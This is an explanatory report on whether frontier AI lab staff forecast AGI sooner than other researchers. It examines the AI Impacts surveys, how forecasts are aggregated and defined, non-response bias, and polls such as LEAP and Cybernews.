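# Survey evidence on whether frontier AI lab staff expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers

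## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison needs

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and their staff have a reputation for expecting it much sooner than other AI researchers do.

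Some published forecasts seem to support this reputation. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Early that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. Both remarks appear in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The combined forecast of the 1,580 whose answers it analysed gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The executives were therefore forecasting two to four years ahead, compared with about eighteen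 for the researchers.

The wider claim that insiders as a group hold shorter timelines has several sources. Gizmodo contrasted a "Silicon Valley" timeline with the average expert's view. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reported an "epistemic divide" among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, with academics more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth.

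None of this measures when lab employees expect AGI. Gizmodo's "Silicon Valley" is a handful of executives, Coxon was describing his former colleagues' fears, and the divide that Field and colleagues describe is over what happens once AI can do AI research. Part of the fifteen-year gap may well be a real difference of opinion, but part of it comes from comparing different things, and separating the two requires defining terms carefully.

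### One forecast, many dates

A timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. People often give a single year, but a complete timeline gives the probability that AI will reach that level by each future year. The 50% year is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

Suppose Ines, a university researcher, and Tom, an engineer at an AI company, both give AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2045. One article could accurately report that Tom thinks AGI could come as soon as 2028, and another that Ines does not expect it until 2045. Readers would see a 17-year gap between two people with the same forecast, because one article used the 10% year and the other used the 50% year.

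The same mistake can also hide a disagreement. Suppose Tom changes his mind and now gives a 50% chance by 2035, while Ines still gives a 25% chance by 2035. Comparing his 50% year with her 25% year would make them appear to agree, even though their forecasts are ten years apart.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the years by which several groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. It lists 2026 for the leaders of AI companies (as of January 2025) and about 2032 for published researchers (as of 2023), a gap of six years. The researchers' more familiar 50% year was 2047, and comparing that with the leaders' 2026 would widen the gap to 21 years. The six-year gap is also uncertain, because neither Amodei nor Altman attached a 25% chance to any year in the remarks above. The leaders' entry must therefore rest on interpretation, and 80,000 Hours lists the leaders' definition of AGI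 as unclear.

To get a group's 50% year, an analyst also has to combine the individual forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how this works for the AI Impacts surveys. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, merges the curves into one, and reads off the year at which the merged curve reaches 50%. Both the fitting and the merging involve judgement calls, and possibly no respondent would endorse the resulting year. A chief executive's date involves no such fitting or merging.

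Comparing forecasts by calendar year is also safer than comparing them by years from the survey date. The 50% year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, so it moved 19 years earlier. The wait from the survey date fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, but eight of those years were just the time between the surveys.

### What has to arrive

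The AI Impacts surveys avoid the term AGI and ask instead about two events, each with its own definition. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. HLMI would therefore count as reached even if no business had yet bought the machines. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording.

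Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when every occupation could be fully automated. In the survey where the 50% year for HLMI was 2042, the 50% year for FAOL was 2098. Respondents gave this much later date even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, which might suggest that FAOL would follow soon after HLMI.

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This is a lower bar than HLMI, which the surveys define as requiring the ability to do every task.

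### Leaders, staff and the Bay Area

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. When people say that "the labs" expect AGI soon, they may mean lab leaders (the founders and senior executives who make public forecasts) or lab staff (their employees). "San Francisco" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either group or anyone who lives in the Bay Area. There are therefore three separate comparisons: lab leaders with researchers, lab staff with researchers, and Bay Area residents with people elsewhere.

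Lab leaders are few, and they reached their positions partly by being optimistic about AI. 80,000 Hours points out that they want to promote their own work and raise money, and also that they have the best view of unreleased systems. Either could make a chief executive's public forecast differ from what an engineer at the same company would say in private. Engineers may also disagree among themselves. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A speech by Amodei is good evidence of what he is willing to forecast in public, but weak evidence of what several thousand employees at several companies believe. A poll of those employees would be equally weak evidence of what he privately believes.

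Staff who speak publicly are a poor substitute for staff in general. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began to publish video interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania described the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are evidence that some insiders hold alarming views, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

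Both lab staff and university researchers can be found inside and outside the Bay Area. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many lab staff live far from California, while two of the universities from which Field and colleagues drew their participants, Berkeley and Stanford, are in the Bay Area. Not everyone in the region shares the excitement about AGI. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce has its head office in San Francisco, has called it an example of "hypnosis", as Gizmodo noted. If Bay Area residents do expect AGI sooner than people elsewhere, the reason could be that more of them work at labs, or that ideas spread among neighbours and friends. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to compare people in the same kind of job in different places.

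Lab staff publish papers, so any survey of published researchers includes some of them. Comparing lab staff with *other* researchers therefore requires knowing who employs each respondent.

### Four conditions

A difference between two groups' forecasts reflects a difference in belief only if both groups forecast the same event, answer the same form of question, and answer at about the same date. The respondents must also be representative of their groups.

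A fair comparison first needs forecasts of the same event, and the opening contrast lacks this. Amodei spoke of systems better than *almost* all humans at *almost* all things. The definition of HLMI has no "almost", and it also requires the machines to be cheaper. A person could consistently expect Amodei's systems in 2027 and HLMI in 2042, if the last few tasks look hard or the hardware looks expensive. The non-profit AI Futures Project runs an open forecasting survey that also uses the letters HLMI, but there they mean AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. The median answer for 2025 was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is twelve years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, but the two groups were answering about different events.

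*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. This forecast is more precise than most remarks by executives, but it is not about HLMI, because a system could design a better AI and still be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof.

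The form of a question can affect the answers even when the event stays the same. AI Impacts gives some respondents a set of years and asks for the probability of the event by each one (the fixed-years form). It gives others a set of probabilities and asks for the years (the fixed-probabilities form). It assigns the forms at random, according to its *FAQ*, so any systematic difference between the two sets of answers is a framing effect, a change caused by the question's wording or layout. Sarma and colleagues estimate such effects at ten to fifteen years for a single definition, about as large as the gap between leaders and researchers that needs explaining.

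Respondents to different surveys may also be predicting different things, and one widely reported figure was misread for this reason. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, included a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which, among other things, AI outcompetes any human software engineer. Gizmodo wrote that the experts gave this only a 23% chance. The experts had actually estimated the share of LEAP panellists who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. That share can differ from the scenario's probability. For example, an expert certain that progress would land halfway between "rapid" and the next scenario down might expect the panel to split evenly, and would answer 50% despite having no doubt about the technology. The institute later changed its report to match the question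 as asked, according to a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

The dates in the opening contrast are fairly close, since the executives spoke within weeks or months of the survey. Later comparisons are likely to mislead, because AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026. Anyone who now compares them with Clark's forecast is comparing opinions 17 months apart. The 50% year for HLMI had moved five years closer in the fourteen months before that survey, so a lag of this length can produce a gap even if where people work has no effect on their forecasts.

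It is hard to tell how far opinion has moved since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an early October 2026 poll by the trade publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, in which 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. This does not establish that researchers' views are moving closer to the executives', because the poll was small and defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. The date, the event being forecast and the sample also all changed at once, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of them.

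AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and got replies from about one in ten. A low response rate biases the result only if those who reply think differently from those who don't, but a larger sample will not fix this non-response bias. AI Impacts also warns that its invitation list probably under-represents frontier-lab researchers, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes names. This makes the survey less representative of the whole field, but it matters much less if the survey is used only to represent "other researchers" in a comparison with lab staff. The lab staff's answers would then have to come from a separate survey with the same question and an equally careful sample.

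Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, represent neither lab staff nor other AI researchers, and their forecasts are a useful check on both. However, as 80,000 Hours also cautions, skill at predicting next year's political events may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

The available kinds of evidence meet the four conditions to different degrees. Surveys of published researchers define the event and control the wording, but they reach few people inside the labs. Panels such as LEAP can ask several groups the same question in the same round, so the fairness of their comparisons depends almost entirely on which lab employees agreed to take part. Polls and interviews of lab staff reach the right people, but many have no matching group of outsiders. Public statements by lab leaders usually have a clear date, but the speaker chooses the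 event, the wording and whether to give a probability.

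## Surveys of published machine-learning researchers

News stories that give the year in which "AI researchers" expect human-level AI usually take it from one of the four AI Impacts surveys, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually treat their combined forecast as the view of the field, and therefore as the view that lab staff supposedly disagree with. The forecast is a sounder measure than many critics assume, but it provides very little information about lab staff.

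### From an invitation to a 50% year

AI Impacts recruits its survey respondents from conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish most of their work. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It tries to find an email address for every author and invites everyone it can reach. It doesn't screen authors for expertise, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper gets the same invitation as the head of a research institute.

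People who are worried or excited about AI may be more likely than others to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tries to limit this effect by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also announces the survey in advance, sends several reminders and pays participants about $50 each. In 2022 the response rate rose from 8 or 9% before the reminders to about 17% by the end.

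Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This lets AI Impacts ask many more questions than one person would have the patience to answer, while the people who see each question are still a fair sample of everyone who took part. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, AI Impacts explained after some readers took the small number of answers to particular questions to mean that most respondents had skipped them. The most skipped question, which 90% of those who saw it still answered, was about how many years it would take before AI could do the job of an AI researcher.

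The HLMI forecasts also assume that science continues undisrupted, a condition news stories tend to leave out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives 2047 as the 50% year under that condition. A war that destroyed the main chip factories, or a long ban on training large models, could delay HLMI by decades without proving the respondents wrong. They would presumably have given somewhat later dates if they had taken such events into account, so comparing their 50% year with an executive's unconditional forecast makes the disagreement look slightly smaller than it is.

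AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Only two numbers control the curve's shape, so it usually passes close to these three points rather than exactly through them. AI Impacts then merges the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year.

The choice between the mean and the median has a large effect on a group's forecast date. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, a 40% and a 15% chance of arriving by 2042. Their mean is 50%, so 2042 is the group's 50% year. Their median is only 40%, so an analyst who used the median would report a later date. With other answers, the median could give an earlier date.

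Adamczewski, who reanalysed the surveys, rated the effect of switching to the median as high, but had very low confidence that it would be an improvement. He was much more confident about using flexible curves that fit each person's answers better, but these hardly changed the result. The method of averaging therefore matters much more than the choice of curve, and there is no agreed way to do it. If a poll of lab staff reports the median of its respondents' dates and AI Impacts reports an average of curves, the results could differ by years even if both groups hold the same mix of opinions.

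### The falling date

| Survey | Where the authors had published | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

The third column counts everyone who took part, but fewer people made a forecast for HLMI because questions were assigned randomly. The 2022 entry has two dates, though the one-year difference doesn't matter here. Portfolio gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues put the 2023 result 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060.

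The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved about 18 years earlier in two and a half years. Most of this change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, which is the obvious explanation, although the surveys can't confirm it.

AI Impacts asked almost identical questions each time, so new wording can't account for the change. The move from two venues to six in 2023 may have contributed to that year's 13-year drop, which was the sharpest. If authors at the four added venues had always expected HLMI sooner, the date would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. But the new venues are unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the date fell by another five years in the next survey, which used the same six. The much later dates for full automation of labour also fell, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098.

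The size of any gap between lab leaders and researchers therefore depends heavily on which survey one uses. If an executive had forecast 2027 in the summer of 2022 and again in December 2024, the gap between that forecast and the researchers' 50% year would have shrunk from 33 years to 15, entirely because the researchers' forecast changed. Articles that still cite the 2023 result overstate the gap by five years compared with the latest survey, and probably by more compared with what researchers think now.

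*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 296 of them made forecasts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. That date is similar to those from the other two surveys, but the comparison is inexact because, as AI Impacts points out, Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI. They used the term to mean *human*-level machine intelligence, reached when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

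This is an easier standard to meet than being better and cheaper at every task, so it should have produced an earlier date, but the date was almost the same as the ones AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have been more pessimistic in 2019, or respondents may have answered with a general idea of "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the exact definition. In the second case, differences in definition explain less of the gap between these researchers' forecasts and the labs' than they appear to.

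Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, which the AI Impacts surveys do not do. This group's combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that researchers' timelines lengthened. The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, but they sample a new set of authors each time, so their trend reflects both people changing their minds and new people entering the field. Researchers who joined because of ChatGPT, for example, might well expect HLMI sooner than those who answered in 2016.

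Definitions can also change when other people report the results. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in the 2023 survey as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", but that wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A reader who relied on this description would think researchers expected to wait until 2047 for a system merely as good as a typical worker at most jobs, and would greatly overestimate how much they disagree with the labs.

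### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to its most recent survey, intending to reach people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. These figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site.

The figure of 19,874 invitations overstates how many researchers had a chance to take part, because many invitations went to the wrong people. AI Impacts discarded 472 replies, 23% of the total, because they came from people invited by mistake. If people invited by mistake were as likely to reply as the real authors, about 4,600 invitations went to the wrong people and the response rate among real authors was still about 10%. If they were less likely to reply, which seems plausible, more invitations went to the wrong people and the response rate among real authors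 was above 10%.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that respondents were divided about AI and that people alarmed about superintelligence did not dominate the sample. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. For the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. If people alarmed about superintelligence had dominated the sample, one would expect many more votes for slowing down and a different order of worries.

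The median probability that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Over the same period, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved five years earlier, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The simplest explanation is that researchers saw fast progress in 2024 and updated both forecasts. But people who already took advanced AI seriously may have kept responding while others lost interest, which would produce the same changes without anyone updating. Comparing respondents with non-respondents could help separate these explanations, and AI Impacts has described such a comparison for 2023.

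### Who does not reply

A response rate of 10 or 15% is fairly normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%. Surveys with larger invitation lists had lower rates, and the expected rate was about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a survey published in 2025 and had a response rate of 4%.

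A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large error. In the December 2024 survey, the average probability of HLMI by 2042 was 50%, but 90% of those invited did not reply. If the nonrespondents would have given an average of 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41%. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, a nine-point shortfall would put the true 50% year four or five years later than 2042. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 60%, it would be four or five years earlier. A fairly modest difference of ten points between respondents and nonrespondents could therefore move the date by about as much as it moved between the last two surveys.

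In 2023, AI Impacts used publicly available details to check whether the people who answered its survey differed from a large number of those who hadn't. According to AI Impacts, women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and the women who did take part expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since only about one in ten of the people invited were women, their lower participation can't have shifted the results much.

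People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. This bias makes the published date too late, though probably not by much. If such people made up 40% of those invited, they would still have been about 34% of those who replied. Equal response rates would have put the researchers' forecast slightly closer to the labs'.

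Other possible biases run the opposite way. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think human-level AI is a fantasy may not want to spend fifteen minutes estimating when it will arrive. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond, since many of them know about the survey and like it. If either group also expects HLMI early, its higher response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

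AI Impacts estimated how large the safety group could be by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About a tenth (10.3%) chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 2023 result on extinction. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because that is a different question and the 50% year for HLMI comes from averaging everyone's probabilities. If a tenth of respondents had very short timelines, they would have little effect on a median, but each would make the averaged date slightly earlier. The same check on HLMI dates would be more useful here and easy to run with the survey data,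 but AI Impacts' account of its method does not include one.

In 2024, AI Impacts also included a link in its emails where people who did not want to take part could explain why, and 12 people used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, saying they expected research of this kind to have bad consequences, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve answers from among thousands of people are too few to estimate how many declined for such reasons, and those who said they had no time might have made time if the subject had interested them more.

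The biases that AI Impacts has been able to measure are small. Biases related to people's opinions about AI matter most, but they are the hardest to measure because a survey doesn't record the opinions of people who don't reply. An error of a few years in either direction is quite possible. For non-response alone to explain the fifteen-year gap between the researchers' 2042 and an executive's 2027, non-respondents would need to have radically shorter timelines than respondents, and nothing in the 2023 comparison suggests a difference that large.

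### Why lab staff are missing

Many lab employees never receive an invitation, and response rates don't account for them. AI Impacts invites people who have published papers at particular venues, so a researcher's chance of inclusion depends on whether their employer lets them publish there.

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published conference papers, so it missed lab staff who had not published at those venues. For example, it would have contacted a postdoctoral researcher with three conference papers accepted in 2023, but not a frontier-lab researcher whose best work that year went into a commercial product and was described publicly only in a report on the company's website. As frontier labs publish less at these conferences, more of their researchers are left out, and those still on the list make up a shrinking share of both the list and their own companies' researchers.

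The lab employees who remain on the list may also come mostly from teams whose work is less secret, because a company has more reason to hold back a paper on how it trained its newest model than one on a theoretical question or the safety of older systems. These employees may know less about unreleased models than their missing colleagues. Access to such models is one of the main reasons lab staff might have better-informed timelines, so a venue-based survey may miss the people whose opinions would be most interesting.

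The delay between publication and survey also makes the affiliation printed on a paper an unreliable guide to where its author works. People who had published in 2023 answered in December 2024. By then, some who had written their papers as students had joined a lab, and others had left a lab for a university or a start-up. The printed email address can stop working too. In 2023, AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Emails are more likely to bounce for people who have just changed jobs, and in recent years many researchers have moved to labs.

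The surveys miss many lab staff, but some arithmetic suggests that this does not make the date of 2042 far too late. If lab staff make up 5% of respondents and give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042, everyone else must average about 48% for the overall average to be 50%. If lab staff really make up 15% of the field, weighting them correctly would raise the average to about 53%. With the average rising by two percentage points a year, the 50% year would then come about a year and a half earlier. Even if lab staff were 95% sure of HLMI by 2042, it would come less than two and a half years earlier.

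These shares are invented, but the conclusion holds for any plausible ones. Lab staff are a minority of AI researchers, so leaving most of them out has only a limited effect on the combined forecast. Similarly, the few who do take part barely affect how well the survey measures the views of researchers outside the labs. In the example, removing them would lower the average from 50% to 48%, and the average would reach 50% less than a year later.

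The combined forecast can't show whether lab staff have shorter timelines. If they are 5% of respondents, even a very large difference of opinion would barely change the combined result. AI Impacts could have found a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2042 whether its lab respondents expected HLMI in 2030 or in 2045. Only a breakdown by employer could distinguish these cases.

AI Impacts has compared industry and academic respondents on extinction risk, but its account of the comparison gives no HLMI dates for either group. It wanted to know whether people who recognised its name were inflating the extinction results, and reasoned that recognition would probably be more common in industry than in academia. In the 2023 data, the median probability of extinction or similar was at least 5% in both groups. Concern about extinction is therefore not confined to one group, but the medians could still differ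 (5% in one and 15% in the other, for example).

A breakdown of HLMI dates by industry and academia would only partly answer the question. "Industry" includes everyone who does machine learning for a bank, a carmaker or a drug company, as well as the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. If lab staff were a fifth of the industry respondents and expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, the industry group might come out only about two years ahead of academia. Frontier lab staff could therefore differ a lot from everyone else even if industry and academia differed little. To measure that difference, the survey would need to ask people which company they work for and get enough replies from lab staff for their combined forecast to be informative.

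### Two polls that did not use HLMI

Two other polls of researchers that often come up in discussions of timelines appear to conflict. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many readers took this to mean that most researchers think AGI is far away.

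The question was about method, though, not timing. Someone can believe that scaling up today's models will never produce AGI and still expect it by 2032 because they think researchers will find the missing ideas by then. Lab staff could just as easily hold this view, since their employers also look for new methods. The result would be evidence of a gap only if a similar poll had found much more faith in scaling among lab staff, and even then the gap would be about how AGI will arrive rather than when.

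Respondents to the October 2026 Cybernews poll gave strikingly early dates for AGI. According to Playtech, 46.6% said that AGI already existed or would within two years, and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Two thirds therefore expected AGI by about 2031, and the median answer was three to five years. Taken at face value, this would put ordinary researchers only a few years behind the most optimistic executives.

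It should be read with caution because Cybernews set a much lower bar for AGI than HLMI, although it did require a system to handle tasks it had not trained for. A respondent could decide that an existing chatbot clears this bar and still think that HLMI, which requires a system to do *every* task, is decades away. The bar also mattered within the poll. When Cybernews asked about superintelligence, defined as a system far better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, only 5.9% said that it already existed, and another 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

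Respondents only needed to have contributed to a preprint to qualify, so the poll may have included many people who would not be on AI Impacts' list. It is unclear how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, and nearly ten on the 46.6% who said it exists or will within two years.

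Their views on policy also differ from those in the AI Impacts survey. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. In December 2024, 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred a slower pace. The questions were different and nearly two years of rapid progress separated the two polls, but the polls may also have reached different kinds of people.

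The Cybernews answers are not very consistent with each other either. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. If AGI already exists, current methods must have been enough to build it, but about 23 people said it exists and only about 20 said current methods are enough. So at least three of the 103 respondents gave answers that are hard to reconcile, and the number could be higher because the 20 may not all be among the 23. Some respondents may have been thinking of today's chatbots when they answered the question about dates and of something much more capable when they answered the question about methods.

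## Experiments on question wording

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question, so the groups who see different versions differ in employers, ages and opinions only by chance. If several hundred people who saw one version give much later dates than several hundred who saw another, the difference must come from the questions.

AI Impacts tries to catch misunderstandings in advance by asking trial respondents to say aloud what they think each question means. Its early surveys showed that seemingly unimportant wording choices affected answers, so it has kept the competing versions in every later survey. Some of these choices have very large effects on the timelines respondents give.

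### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. AI Impacts wrote them as two routes to the same forecast. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, listed the FAOL question as one of three ways of eliciting HLMI predictions and called the two "logically similar". The later paper by Grace and colleagues gives the wordings in full:

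| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be feasible | Unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Whatever the occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" with better results and at lower cost than people |
| What to ignore | Anything where being human is itself the advantage | The same |
| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
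| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None about occupations | Dates for four named occupations, then for one that the respondent expects to be among the last |

In all four surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was far from the equivalent year for FAOL. The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio. The last column shows the number of years from the survey to the FAOL date divided by the number of years to the HLMI date.

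| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Difference | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Under a strict reading of the definitions, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Every occupation consists of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, calms frightened patients and decides when to call a doctor. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The FAOL definition even refers to an occupation as "the task". It also requires only that suitable machines *could be built*, while the HLMI definition requires machines that *can* already do the work, so FAOL should perhaps come a little sooner.

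Different respondents gave dates for HLMI and FAOL, so the inconsistency is in the group's combined answers, and no individual has necessarily contradicted themselves. A few extreme answers don't explain it, because in the 2016 survey the median answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% chance was 100 years away. At least half of those who answered in that form therefore gave a century or more.

The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. About half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A 50% year of 2098 is well beyond that range, so that date depends partly on how the fitted curve continues after the last answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks the event may never happen. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the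 HLMI date moved one year earlier, which suggests the FAOL dates are noisy.

In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. This ten-year gap is much smaller than the 69-year gap between the dates for a 50% chance. The two questions therefore produce fairly similar estimates of how soon human-level AI *might* arrive.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the difference. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team was still unsure but thought the different definitions and wordings might contribute.

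People may read "task" as something small and well specified, like many of the tasks elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the survey's 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, including folding laundry and fine-tuning a language model without help. Someone who pictures a long list of such tasks might expect machines to do them all by the 2040s but still think a whole job requires more, such as choosing what to work on or noticing that the original plan was a mistake.

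Forecasts for single occupations give this explanation some support. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053, all before the 50% date for HLMI (2061). But their 50% date for automating the job of AI researcher was at least 80 years away (2096 or later), whether they had studied in Europe, North America or Asia. Respondents therefore expected machines to do every task at least 35 years before they could do this job, so those who answered the HLMI question can hardly have been counting AI research as a task.

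The same result counts against a narrower version of the explanation, in which people take "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical work. Respondents expected AI research to be automated more than forty years later than surgery, even though AI research is mostly desk work and surgery requires great manual skill. They may have thought their own job unusually difficult because they knew it firsthand. If so, surgeons might expect surgery to be automated last.

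Question order could also matter. Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents had already estimated when the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher would be automated. They had also thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and given a date for it. A person who has just written 2100 for AI researchers can't consistently write 2050 for all occupations together. People who answered the HLMI question had no such list of hard cases, so they could give an early date without noticing a conflict.

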